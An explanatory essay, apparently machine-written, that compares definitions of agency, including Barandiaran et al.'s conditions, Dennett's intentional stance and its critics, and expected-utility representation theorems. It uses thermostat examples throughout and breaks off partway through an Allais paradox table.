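# What counts as an agent: intentional-stance, expected-utility and information-theoretic definitions compared

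## What does a definition of agency have to settle?

An agent is something that acts. Philosophers mostly apply the word to people who do things for reasons, economists to anyone who chooses between options, biologists to organisms that keep themselves alive, and computer scientists to programs and robots that sense their surroundings and respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because any two things that affect each other causally act on each other. A definition of agency has to pick out a narrower class of things and say what they have in common.

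A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, a stone falls off a ledge, and a bacterium swims towards food. Physics governs all three, and all three tend to end up somewhere predictable, so neither fact settles which of them are agents. Hardly anyone would call the stone an agent, but people have disagreed about the thermostat for decades. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) list Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook among the works that count simple feedback systems as agents, and the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas among those who reply that a thermostat only behaves as if it were one. The dispute continues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sets a minimum standard for being an agent and places the thermostat below it because it has little more than a setpoint.

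A definition of agency has to explain its verdicts on such cases rather than just list them, and the explanation shouldn't presuppose the answer. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. To apply this to the thermostat, you have to know already whether a thermometer perceives and whether closing a switch is acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) make this complaint about most of the definitions they review in *Defining Agency*.

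A definition also has to settle where the system ends and its environment begins. A thermostat, for example, might include the heater, the wiring or even the person who set the dial. Many formal accounts take this boundary as given. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) assumes a clearly identified system that takes inputs and returns outputs. That assumption is harmless for a robot on a bench, but much less so for a moving pattern such as a "glider" in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that methods which identify patterns one time step at a time cannot determine which glider is which when two collide.

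A definition also has to give either a yes-or-no answer or a graded one. Orseau and colleagues compute a probability that a system is an agent. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many layers of structure a system has inside it and how deep they go. A probability of 0.5 can express an observer's uncertainty about whether a system is an agent, even if agency is all-or-nothing, whereas a degree of agency of 0.5 would be a fact about the system.

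### Intentional action, and two weaker notions

Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) set the terms of the modern philosophical debate. On the standard conception that came out of their work, an agent is anything that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because it resulted from an intentional act.

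The standard theory adds that an event is an intentional action if the right mental states (a desire and a matching belief, say, or an intention) cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" has proved very hard to define. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of the man hanging from it, but the intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His intention caused the movement he had in mind, but the slip was not something he did.

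On the standard theory, whether the thermostat and the bacterium are agents depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who require internal states with the right contents. Davidson thought that only language users have such states, which excludes dogs as well as the bacterium. Daniel Dennett instead ties the attribution of beliefs and desires to success in predicting behaviour. The standard theory by itself doesn't decide between these positions. Part of the reason may be that philosophers, as O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency*, have worked more on intentional actions than on what an intentional agent is. A theory that asks which of a person's movements are actions can take for granted that the person is an agent, but it can't assume the same of a thermostat.

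Barandiaran and colleagues start with a basic description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They expect nobody to dispute this description, and they draw from it three conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line.
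- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what passes between it and the environment, at least some of the time.
- Normativity: the activity answers to a norm that the system itself generates, so that it can fail. A planet can't fail to obey the laws of motion, but a bacterium can fail to find food.

Their own test cases show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
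|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down. One might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still going somewhere. One might look for statistical influence of the system on the environment, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker, which they call modulation:

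dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which the two interact. The equations for S and E treat system and environment alike. The equation for p breaks this symmetry because, over some interval T, the system's own state changes one of the conditions in Q. The diver's muscles do this at take-off, when they replace standing on rock with free fall. The authors concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, so the definition still depends partly on the observer they wanted to remove from it.

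In their final definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to keep that organisation going. "Autonomous" here means a network of processes in which each one depends on another, enables another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Metabolism is the model case. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the account to require metabolism, and infers that artificial systems lack even this minimal agency. That reading looks too strict, because Barandiaran and colleagues write that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they leave room for other self-sustaining networks, such as habits or patterns of neural activity. They do not accept a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms that somebody else imposed, as when a user sets a device's target with a dial. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*,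 argues that the notion of agency built on autonomy can support a claim of agency for groups or for combinations of humans and machines, while the notion built on intentions cannot.

Biehl uses a less demanding working definition, in which an agent is a distinguished entity that is contained in a strictly larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Biehl calls this definition very weak because any goal counts, whether or not it serves the entity's survival. Much of the thesis is about what a "distinguished entity" is. Biehl proposes that it is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this criterion, so perception, action and goal-directedness are needed to separate agents from other such entities. The thesis formally defines perception and action, but not goal-directedness.

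### Being an agent, detecting one, and finding the idea useful

Agency raises three separate questions: what makes something an agent, how anyone could tell that it is one, and when it is useful to describe it as one. Writers on agency often don't keep these questions separate.

Barandiaran and colleagues define what an agent is. Orseau and colleagues mostly address detection, or how probable it is that an agent produced a given record of inputs and outputs. Even a good detector can miss an animal that sits still for the whole recording, because its behaviour gives little sign that it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and also gives an algorithm that looks for such changes in experimental data.

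*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) describes a thought experiment about the usefulness of explaining behaviour by goals. A scientist with no notion of minds or purposes studies a small blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within five seconds. In over 90% of trials the blob ends up under the chute from which the ball falls, and it never exceeds a certain speed. The scientist knows nothing about the blob's insides, but she can work out which side of the midline it will be on after three seconds, because from the other side it could not reach the right chute in time. She has predicted the nearer future from the further future, which is how people reason when they explain behaviour by a goal. This reasoning works for her whether or not the blob is "really" an agent, though someone with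 the blob's wiring diagram might never need it.

Dennett would resist separating whether it is useful to treat a system as an agent from whether it is one, since on his view predictive success settles when it is right to ascribe agency. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adapts Dennett's idea by requiring that talk of beliefs and goals be consistent with the system's physical dynamics, rather than that it improve prediction. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world.

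Both papers by Virgo and co-authors belong to a research programme on "as-if agency". Its members ask whether a system behaves as some theory of rationality prescribes, and set aside whether it is truly an agent. McGregor and colleagues repeat an earlier formulation, in which a system is an as-if agent with respect to (R, C) if its effects on its environment are roughly the rational decisions under a theory R with cognitive parameters C, such as beliefs and goals. A system is therefore an as-if agent only relative to a theory and a set of parameters. A thermostat might be one relative to the theory that agents maximise their chance of success, with the goal of a comfortable room and the belief that the heater warms it.

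In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say explicitly that the observer supplies the goal. Their example of a good thermostat keeps the temperature between 19 and 25 °C. Anyone can measure how the temperature changes, but the observer adds the judgement that it *should* stay in that range, and a different observer could choose a different range. McGregor and colleagues likewise expect that several attributions will usually fit the same behaviour, and they count this as a strength of the approach. The approach is attractive because Dretske and Russell could both use it. Even if thermostats lack something that true agents have, it is still worth knowing in what sense they act like agents.

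### The working tools

A few mathematical ideas recur in nearly all the accounts, and a small example can introduce them. In the example, a room is cold or warm at random, each half the time. The room's thermostat has a sensor that reads "cold" or "warm" and is right 90% of the time in either case.

A **policy** is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output, given the system's past inputs and outputs. This thermostat heats with probability 1 after the reading "cold" and 0 after "warm"; with a sticky switch, those probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05. A policy contains more information than a recording of the system's behavior because it covers every possible sequence of inputs, not only the one that occurred.

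**Expected utility** is the average utility of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the utility is 1 when the heater's state suits the room and 0 when it doesn't. Following the sensor has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and always leaving the heater on has 0.5. When decisions stretch over many steps, Orseau and colleagues add up the utilities, multiplying each by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a unit of utility two steps away counts as 0.81.

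**Entropy** measures uncertainty: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. The state of the room, like a fair coin, has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A variable with two possible values, one of which occurs 90% of the time, has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. The room's state has 1 bit of entropy before the reading and 0.47 bits after it, so the sensor carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the room. Mutual information does not measure whether a system gets things right. A sensor that is right half the time carries no information, while one that is always wrong carries the full bit, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse the reading.

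**Code length** can measure both how well a hypothesis predicts data and how much description the hypothesis itself needs. If a hypothesis gives some data the probability P, an ideal code based on it needs −log₂ P bits to record the data. Suppose an observer watches the room and the heater for ten steps, and the heater suits the room in nine of them. The hypothesis "the heater suits the room 90% of the time" needs 0.152 bits for each of the nine matches and 3.32 bits for the miss, about 4.7 bits in all. Treating the heater as a coin flip needs 10 bits. The first hypothesis therefore saves 5.3 bits on the data, but it shortens the total description only if stating it takes less than 5.3 bits more than stating the coin-flip hypothesis. One version of Orseau and colleagues' method includes this trade-off by giving a description of ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ).

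An **intervention** is a change someone makes to one part of a system to see what else changes. Kenton and colleagues write do(Y = y) for replacing whatever normally determines Y with the fixed value y. Seeing the heater on raises the probability that the room was cold from 0.5 to 0.9. Forcing the heater on leaves the probability at 0.5, because the room's temperature no longer affects whether the heater is on. An intervention can also alter a rule, for example by rewiring the heater so that it cools.

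Intentional-stance definitions count a system as an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. Decision-theoretic definitions count it as an agent if it chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Information-theoretic definitions depend on how concisely the system's behaviour can be described in terms of a goal, or on what information the system exchanges with its environment and uses.

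## When does Dennett's intentional stance count something as an agent?

Dennett's term is "intentional system" rather than "agent". In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he applied it to anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Because this means treating the thing as a rational agent, writers on agency have read his account of intentional systems as an account of agents. Dennett later revised the account, mostly to make it depend less on who makes the prediction.

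### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The 1971 paper starts with someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could try to work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This would work in principle, but she would have to trace the effects of her keystrokes through the whole machine until it printed a reply. With computers, people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that an unplugged machine won't answer.

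From the design stance, she ignores what the machine is made of and assumes it will work as designed. If she knows the program, she can predict the reply by following its instructions. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing whether they run on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or, in Dennett's example, if someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent's best hope was to predict their moves from the intentional stance. This means assuming that a program is well designed as well as in working order, and asking what the best move would be, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the position on the board. Assuming good design adds a risk, since a program can run exactly as written and still have a weakness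 that leads to a bad move, but the opponent doesn't need to know how the program works.

The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against a computer, the design stance when she rewrites its program and the physical stance when she repairs it. Taking a stance therefore doesn't commit her to any view about what the machine really is.

### The intentional strategy, step by step

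Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the strategy as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the left hole and some cheese at the right one. It ought to believe that they are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. Without knowing anything about the mouse's training or brain, an observer can therefore predict that it will go right.

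The predictor ascribes the beliefs and desires the system ought to have. The beliefs are all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she normally has no interest in it and so forms no belief about it. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one there. For desires, the predictor starts with basics such as survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them.

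The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when it falls short. She can't drop the assumption of rationality altogether. If she ascribes beliefs to a mouse but doesn't assume that it draws the obvious conclusions from them, she can't rule out that it will walk into a cat's mouth. If she has to add an exception for every situation, she ends up with a list of the system's quirks, which is a design-stance description.

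These rules also answer a well-known worry about circularity. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. A predictor who could choose the beliefs and desires freely could make some pair of them fit almost anything. Dennett accepts that the two depend on each other, but holds that three things outside the circle limit which ones a predictor can attribute: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

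### What the criterion requires

*True Believers* defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", and Dennett says that this is all there is to being a true believer. On this view, an intentional system has a particular belief if and only if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

To count something as an agent, the intentional stance has to predict its behaviour reliably and also provide something that a simpler description doesn't. If reliable prediction were enough, the definition would seem to let in everything. Dennett pointed out in a lecture that one could treat the lectern in front of him as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but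 the prediction is worthless. It adds nothing to the simpler description "it won't move", because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

The intentional stance can add predictive power to a simpler description of behavior. The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to replace talk of beliefs and desires with laws linking stimuli to responses. Dennett imagines a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If the bar is moved slightly further away, a law linking the stimulus to those bodily movements predicts that the mouse will still take four steps and miss the bar. Someone who thinks the mouse wants the food and believes the bar will deliver it expects a fifth step. Both descriptions fit the training trials equally well, but the stimulus-response law gets the new case wrong.

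Dennett counts even the thermostat as an intentional system, though he thinks it is about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. The prediction is reliable, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing from describing it in terms of belief, and Dennett calls such talk a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude. He says the strategy also works for plants. Where there are late spring storms, a gardener should choose apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". It even works a little for lightning, which an electrician described to him as always wanting the best way to ground. Dennett refuses to sort these cases into real believers and things that it is merely convenient to treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting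 would either never end or have to be ended by decree.

But the apple tree hardly meets the second requirement. "This variety blossoms only after a longer warm spell" supports much the same planting advice as calling the tree cautious, and it takes no more words. The mouse is different because we can use its goal to predict movements it has never made before.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if an engineer can do without the intentional stance for thermostats, a clever enough observer could do without it for people. Dennett turned this into a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If a system counted as a believer only when its observer needed the stance, people would not be believers from the Martians'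 point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But they don't see that countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash.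 The Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone without the concepts of belief and desire.

The Martian's prediction is as accurate as the Earthling's, so the intentional stance can't be required always to improve accuracy. The Earthling needs far less information, and her description groups together all the physically different ways the evening could have gone and still ended with a bottle of wine in the drive. The lectern and Martian examples are consistent if the intentional stance is compared with other short descriptions rather than with a complete physics. "It won't move" predicts the lectern's behavior as well as attributing beliefs and desires to it would, but no equally short description predicts the Gardners' behavior as well as their beliefs and desires do.

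### Is belief just a convenient fiction?

Many of Dennett's readers took him to mean that beliefs are useful fictions, and his 1971 paper gave them reason to. In it, he says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He also says that it makes no difference to the prediction whether we call what we ascribe to a computer beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

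Ten years later Dennett admitted that his presentation had sometimes invited this reading, and he rejected it. He said that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work if they did is a perfectly objective matter. In the later essay "Real Patterns", he connected a pattern's reality with how much it lets an observer compress a description of the data.

This is a good answer to the charge that anyone may ascribe whatever they like, but it won't satisfy a realist who thinks a belief is a particular state inside the head that a physiologist could find. Dennett considers it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern that the intentional stance reveals. He treats it as a further question whether a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces that behaviour. In 1981 he thought some version of this idea would probably turn out to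 be right, but on his account being a believer doesn't depend on it.

### Should a thermostat count at all?

Hans Jonas objected to attributing purposes to machines long before Dennett wrote about the intentional stance. In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, he rejected the idea that a torpedo steering itself towards a ship has a purpose. Jonas thought that a machine can serve someone's purpose, but that only a living thing has purposes of its own, because it has needs and will die if it doesn't meet them. On his view, a thermostat has no purpose of its own because nothing is at stake for it if the room freezes.

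Dretske objects that for something to be an agent, "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*). Botanists say that a certain plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske denies that it has any such purpose, since it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Similarly, a thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature falls, and this closes a switch because somebody wired it that way. The strip's meaning "cold" mattered to the designer, but that meaning does not explain the switch closing as a result of the thermostat's own thinking. Bauer points out that Dretske elsewhere accepts natural purposes when discussing what a state represents, so Dretske can allow that the strip represents the temperature and still deny that the thermostat is an agent.

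Dennett replies by making the thermostat more complicated. Nothing in a simple thermostat is specifically about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. It is therefore too generous to grant it even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett then adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the mechanism could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more definite what its states are about. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a mere device turns into something that represents the world.

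That convincingly answers the worry that the account can't tell thermostats from people, but it doesn't answer Jonas's objection, because the improved thermostat still loses nothing if it fails. Dretske might be satisfied by a thermostat that had learned from experience what to do when it was cold, but Dennett's criterion doesn't require learning either. It concerns only how well someone can predict the behaviour, while both critics care about how the behaviour comes about.

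Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who describes himself as being in Dennett's camp, looked for a narrower test. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* treats a thermostat, but not a vending machine, as illustrating the basic pattern of doing what one thinks will bring about what one wants. But in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) adds a "unity condition", on which an explanation by goals must unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, whereas an animal looking for food may sniff, dig, climb or wait, activities united by the goal of getting food. The condition rules out the simple thermostat without appealing to life or learning, and it makes Dennett's second requirement more precise, though it leaves open when two mechanisms count as one.

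### Lookup tables and puppets

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Treating the machine as an intelligent speaker with opinions would be a good way to predict its answers. Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who compiled the conversations. He was arguing against the idea that conversational ability is enough for intelligence, but his example also threatens Dennett's criterion, which likewise sets no condition on how a system works inside.

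The obvious reply is that nobody could build the lookup table. If there are a hundred sensible things to say at each turn, someone who speaks 25 times can take the conversation in 100²⁵ = 10⁵⁰ directions, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. *True Believers* uses the same kind of combinatorial growth to argue that brains must generate behaviour in some compact way, since they are finite and fast yet can keep learning new things almost without limit. So a real system that passes the test across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to be a lookup table.

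This argument supports the criterion as evidence of what a system is like inside, but Dennett also offered it as an account of what it is to be a believer, and such an account must be right about imaginary cases too. If Block's machine existed, Dennett would have to accept it as a believer or add a condition about its internal structure. Accepting it seems more consistent with his view, though many people will find it hard to believe that such a machine has beliefs.

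In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that behaves just like a person but is full of radio receivers, with a Martian computer controlling its every move. Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, denies that this is a counterexample and says that the verdict depends on the details of the controller. If the computer runs only this one body, there is an ordinary agent whose control system is somewhere else. In that case, the predictor was right about the beliefs and desires and wrong only about where the system ends. Peacocke also supposed that the computer works from a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation, and to that extent his example raises Block's problem again.

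### Rival attributions

Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict the same behaviour equally well, and that people from different cultures might ascribe different beliefs to the same person. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. But Dennett insists that there are objective answers about when and why such facts are missing, and that one real pattern doesn't exclude another.

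Dennett also thinks the problem hardly ever arises in practice for systems as complex as people. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpreting a system to breaking a code. The longer the coded message, the less likely two unrelated readings are to both make sense of it.

The analogy holds only if the key is much shorter than the message. With a key as long as the message, a codebreaker can turn the message into any text of the same length. Similarly, someone who may invent a new belief for each thing a system does can explain any behaviour, which is how the lectern could be given beliefs about civilisation. Dennett's rules prevent this by requiring beliefs that fit the system's actual surroundings and desires that fit its needs. McGregor and colleagues' formal version of the stance has no such rules. It leaves out the true environment and allows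 any attribution under which the behaviour would be optimal, even one in which the system believes it lives in a world quite unlike its own. This helps explain why they find many attributions for the same behaviour where Dennett expects few.

### What a formal test would have to decide

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which beliefs and goals one can consistently ascribe to a system, but not which ascriptions are better. They suspect that this depends on the limits on the system's memory and reasoning. Anyone who wants to add Dennett's idea to the framework has to settle several questions that he left open.

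Dennett never says how much the intentional stance must improve predictions for something to count as an agent. He estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves and the computer always chooses one of six good ones, the intentional stance reduces the uncertainty from log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits to log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits, a gain of 2.3 bits per move. For the lectern, the gain is zero. The gain also depends on what one tries to predict. Dennett notes that one can't use the stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but may be able to predict with great confidence which side the politician will take.

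Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on who is predicting it. A child might gain a lot from treating a thermostat as an agent, an engineer gains nothing, and Dennett's Martians gain no accuracy from treating anyone as an agent. Dennett claims that the stance's success is objective, but he doesn't specify whose other methods it has to beat. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his view for people working on AI safety, recommends that they stop arguing about whether the systems they build will "be agents". This advice fits the 1971 paper better than *True Believers*, in which people are believers regardless of how the Martians see them. A formal test could stay objective by fixing a class of rival descriptions in advance, but its verdicts would then depend on that class.

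The Earthling won her contest with the Martian because she needed so little information, but prediction can also take a lot of work. To predict a chess program's next move by finding the best one, the player has to be about as good at chess as the program, and Dennett mentions that she may not be. A test that counted only the length of the description ("it plays to win") would leave out the work of finding that move.

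Real systems also make mistakes, so a test has to allow for some. In the 1971 paper, Dennett argues against building a fixed allowance into the theory of belief. If members of a club of poor chess players made three illegal moves per game without noticing, nobody would conclude that they were playing a variant of chess that allows three illegal moves. By the same reasoning, a formal test should keep its standard of rationality free of any allowance for error, and estimate separately how often the system departs from that standard.

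## What do the expected-utility theorems say about agents?

Dennett's predictor assumes that a system is rational, but Dennett gave no formula for what rationality requires. Decision theory has one, which is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Several theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions already follows this rule, even if she has never calculated a utility. This suggests defining agency by a system's preferences alone, without guessing at its purpose or design.

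### How preferences yield utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. X ≽ Y means that someone finds X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y means that she strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives her X with probability p and Y otherwise. There are four axioms:

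- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, so X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: a small enough chance of a very good or very bad outcome doesn't settle the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1.

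The continuity axiom implies that people who want $10 would accept some small enough risk of death to get it. Some people object that they would never risk their lives for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

The theorem states that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, defined on the outcomes o, such that

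X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation. In other words, au + b represents the same preferences for any b and any positive a, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. She is indifferent between the film and a lottery with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying at home. If we give the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0, the film's utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. We can now predict her choice between two lotteries she has never faced, one with a 50% chance of the concert and the other with an 80% chance of the film, where losing either means an evening at home. Their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.8 ×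 0.6 = 0.48, so we expect her to choose the first. The independence axiom justifies this calculation. Since she is indifferent between the film and a 60% chance of the concert, she should also be indifferent between an 80% chance of the film and a 48% chance of the concert. Utilities of 30 for the concert, 26 for the film and 20 for the evening at home would give the lotteries expected utilities of 25 and 24.8, and so the same prediction.

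Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the numbers don't measure how much the outcomes matter to the agent. The same utilities can describe a person whose options range from terrible to wonderful and a person whose options range from quite bad to bad. Jonas wanted an agent to have something at stake, and a utility function doesn't establish whether it does.

### Deriving probabilities as well

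Most choices don't come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage (1954) therefore replaced lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. In Savage's example, which Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, retells, a cook wonders whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Doing so yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, there are a utility function u and exactly one probability function P such that she ranks each act f by

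U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where s runs over the states. Her bets reveal her beliefs. If she would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she thinks heads more likely.

Savage's axioms require an agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including nonsensical ones. For example, she must rank an assignment in which, if the weather is cold, she drinks lemonade in hot weather. Savage's theory also requires the states to be independent of what she does, which makes it awkward to apply to a smoker who wonders whether quitting would lengthen her life.

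Richard Jeffrey (1965) avoided both problems by letting preferences range over propositions, including propositions about one's own acts. The desirability of a proposition p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true. The smoker can now use the probability of a long life given that she quits. Ethan Bolker proved the matching theorem, which also derives both probabilities and desirabilities from preferences, but usually doesn't fix either of them uniquely. Two probability functions can represent the same preferences and still disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

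### Does maximising make something an agent?

Three claims about these theorems are easy to confuse. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. The second is that any preferences that satisfy the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The third, and most ambitious, is that having such preferences is what makes something an agent. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls this the constitutive reading.

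The theorems prove only that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. They start from preferences over options, so they presuppose someone who has both. The Stanford Encyclopedia stipulates that "agent" stands for an entity capable of deliberation and action. Without that stipulation, the axioms are easy to satisfy. For example, we can rank all lotteries over the stones in a pile by the expected weight of the stone each lottery yields. This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies independence and continuity, and has weight as its utility function. But the pile has no preferences, and the ranking exists whether or not any agent prefers heavy stones.

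The constitutive claim has still had serious defenders. Buchak traces it to philosophers who wanted to infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions. Frank Ramsey (1926) used preferences between bets to measure degrees of belief. Davidson and David Lewis later made rationality a condition of interpreting anyone, and Lewis thought it close to true by definition that rational agents maximise expected utility given their beliefs and desires. But Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief and utilities are or justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

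The economist Maurice Allais (1953) devised choices that test the constitutive claim on people. In this version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

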